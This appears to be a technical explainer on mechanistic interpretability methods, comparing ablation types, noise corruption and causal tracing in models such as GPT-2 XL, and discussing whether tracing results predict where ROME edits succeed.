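The order can reverse in a non-linear model. Suppose the next step squares the signal, so that the intact model always outputs 1. The component's two values, 4 and 6, now have the same effect, so resampling causes no error. The mean, 5, which the component never outputs, makes the signal 0 and gives a squared error of 1. Replacing the component's output with zero makes the model output 25, for a squared error of $24^2 = 576$. The best constant, either 4 or 6, causes no error.

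In an early example from real networks, Morcos and colleagues replaced the outputs of more and more units in convolutional image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They found that using zero did significantly less damage than using each unit's average. A likely reason is that units in such networks often output zero and rarely output their average.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two effects. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that the component was carrying. Spoofing is the extra damage from a badly chosen replacement value, which inserts false or inconsistent information. A spoofed value may make the model treat the input as if it were a different one. It may also conflict with the information other components carry, producing later activations that never arose in training.

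They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two inputs and two labels and depends entirely on one component. If the component's information is missing and the model handles this sensibly, it gives each label a probability of one half, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Replacing the component's value with the one for the other input removes the same information but also misleads the model, which then gives the wrong label a probability of 1, so the loss is infinite.

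To separate the effects, Li and Janson define a total ablation as one whose replacement value is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation qualify, but counterfactual ablation does not, because the altered copy depends on the original. In the 4-or-6 example, a copy that always gives the other value still identifies the input perfectly, with the sign reversed. Adding random noise to a component's activation is also only a partial ablation, since some of the original value remains.

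Among total ablations, the optimal constant always gives the smallest loss gap. The proof is short. Let

$$g(v) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[L(M(X,v), M(X))\big]$$

be the average loss when the component is fixed at $v$, with a loss that is zero when the two outputs agree. Any total ablation draws a replacement $A$ that is independent of the input $X$. Learning that $A = v$ therefore reveals nothing about which inputs are being averaged, and the expected loss given $A = v$ is exactly $g(v)$. So the loss gap $\Delta$ of that ablation satisfies

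$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \;\ge\; \min_v g(v) = g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

because an average cannot be lower than the lowest value that goes into it. Zero and mean ablation are the special cases in which $A$ takes a single value. The argument fails for partial ablations, which can do less damage than the best constant simply by leaving information in place.

Li and Janson conclude that any increase in loss from a total ablation beyond $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ is due to spoofing, because the optimal constant removes just as much information about the input but raises the loss less. In the example, deletion raises the loss by 1, so spoofing accounts for 25 of the 26 added by zero ablation and 1 of the 2 added by resampling. $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ may also include some spoofing, because there may be no value that the rest of the model treats as "no information".

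### Finding the best constant

The mean is the best constant when the loss is squared error and the rest of the model is linear in the component's output. Otherwise the best constant can lie elsewhere. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives a formula for a single unit that shows what moves it, by approximating the loss on each sample $s$ with a parabola of slope $g_s$ and curvature $h_s$ at the original activation $a_s$:

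$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s}{\sum_s h_s} - \frac{\bar g}{\bar h}$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar h$ are the average slope and curvature. The first term is a weighted average in which sensitive inputs count for more. If errors on the inputs that give 6 were three times as costly as errors on those that give 4, the best constant would be 5.5. The remaining term moves the constant in the direction in which the loss falls. It vanishes if the loss measures distance from the intact model's own output, because that distance is already at its minimum when the activation is the original one.

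For a whole head or MLP block, Li and Janson fit a separate constant for each position by gradient descent, starting from the mean. For a head, they fit the short vector that goes into the output projection, so the replacement is always an output the head could produce. Gradient descent may not reach the true minimum, in which case it overestimates the optimal gap.

### Single components in the IOI task

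Li and Janson applied six kinds of ablation to each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks on IOI prompts. They measured the loss gap as the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions.

| Ablation | Gap, averaged over components | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
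| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By their reasoning, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component, 67% of the damage from mean ablation and 82% of the damage from resampling. The averages differ even more than the medians. The average optimal gap is about 9% of the average mean-ablation gap and 12% of the average counterfactual gap, although the optimal and counterfactual gaps are nearly equal for the median component. For a minority of components, counterfactual ablation must therefore do far more damage than optimal ablation. Name movers may be among them, since a name mover's activation from an altered prompt promotes a name that does not appear in the original prompt.

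Ablation methods rank components more consistently than they measure how much each one matters, where their estimates differ severalfold. Mean, resample and counterfactual mean ablation all correlate with counterfactual ablation at about 0.83, and only zero ablation correlates much less. Several methods may therefore give much the same rough list of important heads.

Li and Janson take the correlation of 0.907 with counterfactual ablation as support for optimal ablation, because they regard counterfactual ablation as the best earlier estimate of deletion where a good altered prompt exists. Agreement between the two methods is modest evidence that either is right, because counterfactual ablation can leave information in place and can also spoof.

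### Whether the smallest gap measures importance

Optimal ablation is meant to measure how well the model could have done on the task without the component. If two replacements both remove all information about the input and one harms performance less, the additional harm from the other cannot be due to the missing information. This argument is sound, but the fitted constant could still perform part of the component's function.

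Suppose 90% of the inputs give 6 and only 10% give 4. The best constant becomes 5.8, and its mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.36. If only the sign of the signal is scored, the ablated model is right 90% of the time. The constant now encodes the most common answer, although the component and the way the model uses it have not changed. Mean ablation has the same weakness, since the mean is also 5.8. An experimenter can guard against this by balancing the answers, or by comparing the ablated model with one that always gives the most common answer.

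Fitting a constant also requires choices that zero ablation avoids. Li and Janson fit it to keep the model's predictions close to those of the intact model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, minimises cross-entropy loss on the task data for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the validation loss stops improving. The same ablation can score well on one of these measures and badly on the other. For example, ablating a negative name mover, which works against the correct name, may improve the model's task score while moving its predictions away from those of the intact model. Li and Janson prefer to compare against the intact model because the purpose is to explain what the model does, including the parts that make it worse at the task.

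A fitted constant also has many free parameters. For an MLP block in GPT-2 small, it has 768 at each position, and the definition doesn't limit them to values that the block normally outputs. Testing on new prompts shows whether the constant was tailored to particular sentences, but not whether the constant itself adds something that helps on every prompt in the task.

A small optimal gap is therefore good evidence that the model does not need the component's information about the input, but poor evidence that the model can do without the component. In the squared version of the example, the optimal gap is 0, but the gap from deleting the component is 576. A large optimal gap is more informative than a small one if the constant was fitted well, because it means that no constant could replace the component. Zero ablation, in contrast, is more informative when the model still performs well.

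### How much the choice matters in practice

The choice of replacement sometimes makes little difference. For the five arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reported a loss of 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with averages, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. *Through the Looking Glass* found that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points when it removed the components it had identified, but not when it replaced everything else. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) used the same three methods to track all 16 heads of a tiny transformer through training. The curves had mostly the same shape, but one head showed a peak in importance only under zero ablation.

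Zero and mean ablation should give different results when a component mainly contributes a constant. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) concluded that the first layer of a small model trained to continue number sequences acts as a fixed bias, because mean-ablating the layer raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Zeroing the layer would have removed that bias. But mean ablation may also fail to reveal differences between components. Park and colleagues chose zero ablation for their reasoning models partly because the versions of mean ablation they tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

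No single constant always disrupts a model least. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed "peak ablation", which sets each neuron to its most common value instead of its average. These values differ when a neuron's values are lopsided or form two clusters, as in the 4-or-6 example. The researchers replaced the values of randomly chosen attention neurons in two models that predict the next word (OPT and Mistral), one that fills in missing words (RoBERTa) and one that classifies images (ViT). The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of these models.

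| Model and share of neurons replaced | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 50% | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
| RoBERTa, 50% | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT, 50% | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 90% | 60.1 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 9.5 | 1.0–7.4 |
| RoBERTa, 90% | 73.0 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 2.3–7.6 |

Peak ablation did the least harm in most cases, but zero ablation did better in RoBERTa once 90% of the neurons were ablated, and in ViT the differences between the three constants were within the noise. The best method also depended on the measure, since for RoBERTa at 90%, zero ablation kept the most accuracy but resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss. Resampling did poorly elsewhere, but the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels,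 so this is little evidence about resampling from ordinary prompts.

The choice of replacement can also determine whether an ablation shows an effect. In 2026 an experimenter looked for the attention head behind one feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a long list of features, few of which are active at once, and it responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a clear link between the two, but replacing the head's output with its average raised the activation by 7%. The methods do not always conflict, since ablating head 6 reduced another feature's activation by about 30% with either one.

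These figures come from a single run on one layer and do not prove that head 3 is irrelevant. The average came from the same test sequences, which all contained the kind of repetition that the feature detects. If the head's output signals repetition in all of them, the average may preserve part of that signal. An average over ordinary text would be a better test, because it would keep the constant part of the head's output and remove most of what the head adds only when something repeats.

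## Adding random noise

Ablating with zero, an average or a fitted constant replaces a component's activation. Noise ablation instead adds a random vector $\varepsilon$ to the activation $a(x)$, so later components receive $a(x) + \varepsilon$, which still contains the normal value.

Two other procedures have similar names. One is adding noise to the input, where researchers add random vectors to the embeddings of chosen words, such as "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", before the first layer runs. This damages every component that depends on those words, and in the resulting corrupted run the model often fails to answer "Seattle". The other is "noising", which means copying activations from a corrupted run into a clean run, on the normal input, to see what breaks. Noising need not involve random numbers, because the corrupted run can be an ordinary run on a prompt about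 a different landmark.

### What noise leaves behind

Consider again the component that outputs 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, followed by a step that subtracts 5. If an experimenter adds normally distributed noise $\varepsilon$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ to the component's output, the model's output is off by $\varepsilon$, so the average squared error is $s^2$. An observer who saw only the noisy value could still guess the original by checking whether the value is above or below 5, and would be right with probability $\Phi(1/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

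| Standard deviation of the noise | Increase in loss | Chance of guessing the original value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 84% |
| 3 | 9 | 63% |
| 10 | 100 | 54% |

Mean ablation raises the loss by 1 and reduces the accuracy of the guess to 50%. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 raises the loss by 9 but leaves some of the information in place. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.25 and leaves nearly all of the information. The increase in loss from noise is therefore a poor measure of how much information a component lost.

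Long vectors can retain even more. An embedding in GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, has 1,600 entries. If the entries were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the embeddings of two words would lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 1600} \approx 57$ apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 in every entry also has a standard deviation of 3 along the line that joins them. The noise would have to move the first embedding more than 28 along that line, over nine standard deviations, to bring it closer to the second word's embedding than to its original position. A program that compared the noisy vector with every embedding would therefore almost always find the right word. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, and related words lie closer together, but noise on this scale need not make a word unidentifiable. The model probably fails because it was not trained on embeddings with so much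 noise.

### The three-standard-deviation recipe

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the usual method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They took 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and added normally distributed noise to the embedding of every token in the subject's name. The standard deviation of the noise was three times that of token embeddings in a body of text. With ten draws of noise for each statement, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then restored clean activations to see which ones recovered the correct answer. The rest of the prompt also helps the model, since words like "is in downtown" already narrow the answer to a few well-known cities, so the remaining 8.47% does not measure how much information about the subject survived.

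The variances of independent quantities add up. If the entries of an embedding have mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 9 and the sum has variance

$$1 + 3^2 = 10$$

The vector becomes about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as long. Normalisation shrinks it back before the first attention layer, so an entry that would normally reach the heads as 2 arrives as 0.63, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.95. Meng and colleagues add the noise after adding the position vector, so normalisation also shrinks the information about the word's place in the text. Later components at that position also receive everything at a reduced scale until other contributions outgrow the noise.

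Meng and colleagues write the noise as $\mathcal{N}(0; \nu)$ with $\nu = 3\sigma$. Here $\nu$ is a standard deviation, although the second parameter in this notation is usually the variance. They set $\nu$ to 0.025 for GPT-J. Anyone repeating the experiment who read that value as a variance would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.16, more than six times too large.

Researchers were still using the recipe in 2026, on models quite unlike GPT-2. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) applied it to models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley,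 2026) studied how models weigh conflicting sources, and added noise to the words one source used to describe its methods and statistics.

All three used noise of three standard deviations, but they did not all measure the standard deviation over the same embeddings, so the amount of noise can differ. Lu and colleagues measured it over the model's whole embedding matrix, which gives rare and common words equal weight. Park and Jo measured it over the embeddings of subject names, separately for each model.

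### Choosing the noise level

If the noise is too weak, the model can still recover the answer. When Meng and colleagues used one standard deviation of noise instead of three, GPT-2 XL's answers changed so little that the researchers could hardly tell what restoring a component contributed. Lu and colleagues tested four noise levels on 128 statements in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts in each layer. They measured the fall in logit difference, then restored the contribution of one preselected expert. In the table, the second column assumes an embedding with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last column divides the recovery by the fall.

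| Noise, in standard deviations | Scale of the original signal after normalisation | Fall in logit difference | Recovery from one expert | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.259 | 0.098 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 4.909 | 0.406 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 5.697 | 0.459 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 6.004 | 0.478 | 8.0% |

Noise at two standard deviations produced 86% of the fall and 88% of the recovery seen at three. Noise at one standard deviation produced less than a quarter of either. The share of the fall that was recovered hardly changed, so for this expert the noise level affected the size of the numbers more than the conclusion. The comparison may favor the higher levels, since Lu and colleagues kept only statements on which noise at three standard deviations lowered the logit difference by at least 0.5.

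Meng and colleagues also drew each entry of the noise uniformly from between −3 and +3 standard deviations. This noise has a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, so it is considerably weaker than the usual setting. The effects were smaller but still large enough to trace. They also tried noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings, and this worked too. Such noise varies about as much in total as the one-standard-deviation noise that had proved too weak, so the amount of noise is not the only thing that matters. It does more damage either because it varies in the directions in which real words differ or because its mean shifts every embedding the same way.

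Too much noise disrupts computation unrelated to the word. A head that tracks position or grammar reads the same stretched vector as a head that looks up facts, and its failure can spread to the answer. Two standard deviations are therefore preferable to more if that is enough. The measurements in Qwen3 show that the lower level is strong enough, but not that it causes fewer side effects.

### Averaging over draws

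The result also depends on the random numbers drawn. One draw may push "Space Needle" towards another landmark, while another may push it towards nothing in particular. Meng and colleagues and Pradhan and Goley both averaged over ten draws, which reduces the random error from this source by a factor of about 3.2. Lu and colleagues used a single draw for each statement, which they list as a limitation. The average over their 128 statements can still be fairly precise, but a single draw is weak evidence about any one fact. The corrupted and restored runs should use the same draw, because otherwise the difference between them includes the difference between two samples of noise.

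Some draws barely change the answer, and this causes trouble when researchers report recovery as a fraction of the damage:

$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A gain of 0.02 in the probability of the answer is a recovery of 5% if the noise lowered that probability by 0.40, but 200% if the noise lowered it by only 0.01. Pradhan and Goley limited the influence of such cases by replacing the most extreme 5% of scores at each end with less extreme values. When Park and Jo compared models at matched levels of confidence, they left out facts to which the intact model gave a probability below 0.1. Dividing the average recovery by the average damage, as in the last column of the table above, avoids most of the problem.

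### Noise compared with a similar word

The main alternative to noising a word is to swap it for a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods on several tasks in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers. In each corrupted run of GPT-2 XL, they restored the outputs of a window of several neighbouring MLP blocks at the last token of the subject. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with word swaps. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

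Swapping names removes less information than adding noise. The Colosseum is also a famous European landmark, so a model that reads "Colosseum" still has the information that the two names share, and restoring a component can bring back only what differs. Noise obscures the shared information too, which leaves more to restore. A higher peak under noise may therefore be accurate, because it measures the recovery of more information. Zhang and Nanda explicitly do not claim that the noise results are illusory or inflated. Noise also does not always give the sharper peak. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

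In the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" by either adding noise to it or replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Then they restored one head at a time in GPT-2 small, over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over heads. The two corruptions led to different sets of detected heads under every measure, but the size of the difference varied by measure. By logit difference, noise detected all seven heads that the swap did, plus one duplicate token head. By probability, noise missed an S-inhibition head and a name mover that the swap detected. It also made head 0.10 appear harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by signalling the repeated name. Head 0.10 is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding almost directly, and its usual attention pattern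 largely disappeared under noise.

When Zhang and Nanda measured probability, the swap failed to detect one of the two negative name movers. It left "Mary" with an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that probability by at most 0.03. Noise left "Mary" at 0.13, so restoring a harmful head could lower the probability by more.

The choice of which word to corrupt mattered at least as much as the choice between noise and swaps. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, both methods detected the same five heads by logit difference: the three name movers and the two negative name movers.

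Noise did worse than number replacement on a task in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Replacing 45 with 01 identified five heads by logit difference, four of which earlier studies had also found. Adding noise identified only three of the five, along with two other helpful heads and three apparently harmful ones.

### Whether noise breaks the mechanism

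Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise hides the name and also stops later heads from working normally. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. With a swapped name, they behaved the same way, but with the two names' roles reversed. With noise, they split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21).

This split is weak evidence of a broken mechanism, because a working head that has lost the information about which name is repeated should also divide its attention between the two. Restoring the outputs of the S-inhibition heads gives stronger evidence. These heads normally direct the name movers away from "John", so restoring them should repair the name movers. On a scale where 0 is the logit difference of the corrupted run and 1 that of the clean run, restoring them raised the logit difference to 1.04 under word swaps but only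 0.49 under noise. Some of the damage must therefore reach the answer by a route that the S-inhibition heads do not control. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the noise sends further corrupted information into the name movers, but they call their evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in one small model.

### When noise is a reasonable choice

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words whenever possible and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists. The replacement must make sense in the same place and have the same number of tokens as the original, so that later words keep their positions. These conditions are restrictive. Zhang and Nanda's 145 prompt pairs came from two collections of facts, one of which holds 21,919 records. Adding noise doesn't require a second prompt, so researchers can use it on almost any fact that the model can reproduce.

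Adding noise also suits passages that have no natural counterpart of equal length. In one of Pradhan and Goley's scenarios, a source that describes its method and statistics uses 25 words, while a source that only states its estimate uses 12. Adding noise to the description leaves every token in place, whereas deleting it would shift the position of everything that follows.

A researcher who must use noise can check the result with a method that does not depend on it. Park and Jo did this for two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. They zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive MLP blocks at the last token of the subject and compared the damage, layer by layer, with the recovery they had measured under noise. The rank correlations were 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. Because zeroing can also disturb a model in unnatural ways, they added a third method, which estimates each block's influence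 from gradients in the intact run without overwriting anything. Its correlations with the noise results were 0.90 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream.

These correlations are good evidence that adding noise identified roughly the right layers. They are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because windows of ten layers overlap heavily and produce smooth curves, and two smooth curves that rise and fall in similar places will correlate strongly. The correlations also compare only the order of the layers and not the size of the effects, which is where noise and word swaps disagreed most in GPT-2 XL.

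## Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run

Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" shows that a model needs them to answer "Seattle", but not where in the network the information from those words is at each stage of the run. To find out, researchers keep the noise in the input, restore one activation to its clean value, and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Meng and colleagues call their version of this experiment causal tracing.

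### Three runs

Causal tracing takes three runs for each prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter saves the activations at every layer and position.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same prompt with noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle".
3. In the corrupted run with restoration, the experimenter keeps the noise but overwrites the residual stream at one layer and one position with the saved clean vector. The later layers then run as usual, and they still read noisy vectors at the other positions.

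If $P$ is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, the total effect of the corruption and the indirect effect of the restored state are

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The normalised recovery score is the indirect effect (IE) divided by the total effect (TE). It is 0 if restoring the state does nothing and 1 if it returns the answer's probability to its clean value. For example, if that probability is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run, then TE is 0.50, IE is 0.25 and the score is 0.5. The term "indirect effect" comes from mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the corruption, and the intermediate variable is the restored state.

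As in the noise experiments, prompts on which the corruption does little harm can distort the average. If a second prompt has probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.30, its recovery is 100%. The two recoveries average 75%, but the average IE divided by the average TE is 0.175/0.30, or 58%. Park and Jo average the ratios, while Li and Janson divide the averages, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The formulas also work with logit differences, which Zhang and Nanda use in their experiments.

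### Facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points over their 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single state helped most at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 points, or about 47% of the loss. (An appendix gives the average probability after this restoration as 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points.) When they chose the best layer separately for each statement, the probability rose to 19.5%, a gain of 11 points, but part of that larger gain comes from picking the highest of many values.

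Restoration also worked well at the last word of the prompt in the upper layers. This was expected, because the model computes its prediction from the final vector at that position, so restoring that vector must bring back the whole answer. The effect in the middle layers at the subject was the new finding.

To separate the effects of the MLP blocks and the attention layers, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of one or the other instead of the whole stream. Restoring one output at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers together. At the last token of the subject, restoring the MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, with the peak centred on layer 17, and restoring attention recovered 1.6. At the last word of the prompt, the effect of restoring attention peaked around layer 32, at about 8 points.

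They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gave similar traces. Some prompts did not fit this pattern. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the effective states were at "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric", and in one about the maker of Windows Media Player, they were at "Windows".

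### What a restored state contains

Earlier layers computed the restored vector during the clean run, so restoring it also restores their work. This can be misleading. For example, suppose the stream at the subject has three slots. The first holds the name, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Layer 1 writes twice the name's value into the second slot as a code. Layer 2 writes three times the code's value into the third slot as the answer, which the model outputs. Layer 3 writes nothing. The clean stream ends as (1, 2, 6) and the corrupted stream as (0, 0, 0).

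| What the experimenter restores | Recovery | Recovery with all later layers held at their corrupted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stream after layer 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Stream after layer 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Stream after layer 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Output of layer 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Output of layer 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Output of layer 3 | 0% | 0% |

Restoring the stream after layer 3 recovers the whole answer, although layer 3 does nothing. Restoring only what a layer adds to the stream avoids crediting layer 3, because its output recovers nothing. But this method can still credit a layer with earlier work. Restoring the output of layer 2 recovers the whole answer even though layer 1 looked up the code, because layer 2 computed that output from a clean code. The scores in the middle column add up to 500%, so they are not shares of the answer.

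High recovery therefore shows that a point in the run holds usable information about the answer. The network may have computed that information earlier, using weights in other layers. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 contains the token's embedding plus everything the layers up to that point have added, including what attention has collected from the rest of the name.

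This helps explain why recovery peaks in the middle layers. Restoring the last token in an early layer brings back little information about the other words in the name, which are still noisy. Restoring it in a late layer is too late to undo the effect of the noisy version on later positions. The peak may mark the layers where the vector contains most of the information about the name but has not yet been used at other positions.

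### Cutting off the later MLP blocks

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of restoring a state depends on the MLP blocks in later layers. They recorded the MLP blocks' outputs at the subject token during the corrupted run. Then they restored a clean state at that token as before, but forced every later MLP block there to give its recorded, corrupted output. The restored state could still travel up the residual stream, and attention could still carry it to later positions, but those MLP blocks could no longer process it.

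With the MLP blocks cut off in this way, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers helped nearly as much as before. When they cut off attention instead, they saw no such change. They concluded that a clean state in a low layer is not enough until the middle MLP blocks process it. The same logic applies to the last column of the table above, where recovery changes from 0% to 100% at layer 2, which writes the answer.

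This is better evidence about where computation happens than a recovery score alone, but part of the pattern is automatic. The higher the restored layer, the fewer MLP blocks remain to cut off, so cutting them off must have less effect towards the top of the network. The informative part is how early the difference disappears. Forcing blocks to give corrupted outputs also inserts false information, which could itself disrupt the model. The comparison with attention partly addresses this concern, because the attention outputs came from the same corrupted run and holding them fixed did not have the same effect.

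### Restoring several layers together

Restoring a window of layers makes small effects visible but blurs their location. A ten-layer window centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, and its score belongs to all of them together. Zhang and Nanda tested whether such a score is just the sum of its parts. At the last token of the subject in GPT-2 XL, they restored each MLP output alone, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the highest sum with the highest effect of restoring the same number of layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, joint restoration gave these peaks:

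| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

The single-layer effects had only a weak peak, at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why joint restoration exaggerates it. After a single layer is restored, the next layers still receive a partly corrupted stream and add corrupted outputs of their own, whereas restoring a window of layers overwrites those outputs too. The layers may also perform a step together that none of them can perform alone.

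Measuring effects in probability probably contributes as well. If the corrupted run gives the answer a probability of 0.05 and restoring either of two layers raises its logit by 1, restoring one layer raises the probability to 0.125, a gain of 0.075. Restoring both raises it to 0.28, a gain of 0.23, which is 1.5 times the sum of the separate gains even though the logit increases only add. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with other measures too, joint restoration usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the separate gains.

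The ratio can also fall below 1. In the three-slot example, restoring the output of either layer 1 or layer 2 recovers 100%, and restoring both still recovers 100%, which is half the sum of the two separate effects. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are too small to see.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues used their results to choose which weights to change when they wanted a model to give a different answer. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a store that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k$ is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token. Gradient descent finds a value $v$ that would make the model give the new answer, and ROME then makes the smallest suitable change to $W$ such that

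$$\hat{W} k = v$$

In GPT-2 XL, edits generalized best to reworded prompts when they targeted the middle layers at the subject's last token, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took the agreement between this finding and their restoration results as confirmation that the MLP blocks in those layers store the facts.

Their comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing locates individual facts, it should also predict the best layer to edit for each one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored five neighbouring MLP outputs and took the highest recovery at any token. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers, and scored the edit by how much it raised that answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

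At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between recovery and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, recovery alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. Many facts had their highest recovery outside layers 4 to 9, yet editing within those layers worked for them too.

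One weakness of the first result is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results in the last layer. But the conclusion does not depend on that score, because it also held when Hase and colleagues measured whether edits carried over to reworded prompts and left similar subjects unchanged, and when they tested GPT-2 XL and a second set of facts.

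They then made the editing task more like tracing. With four editing methods, they tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, replacing it with the answer from the noisy run, and forcing the correct answer despite noise on the subject. In these tests, recovery explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the layer explained. That maximum came from forcing the correct answer under noise, which uses the same damaged input as tracing.

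Hase and colleagues argue that tracing measures where a run carries information about a fact, while editing measures where a change to the weights can best alter the answer. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. The two locations can differ. In the three-slot example, layer 3 normally writes nothing, but an edit to it could put any answer into the third slot. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". By the same reasoning, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer held the original fact, so the agreement that Meng and colleagues found is weaker confirmation than they thought.

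An example in *KnowledgeDebugger* by Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) suggests that edits can override a fact without replacing it where it was. They used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, then applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see which tokens ranked highest. In the unedited model, nothing associated with South Africa entered the top ten until layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. Tracing had pointed to layer 7 for this fact, and an edit there gave similar results.

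The layer that tracing selects can also change with the wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, Benz and colleagues obtained these results in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Layer selected by tracing |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
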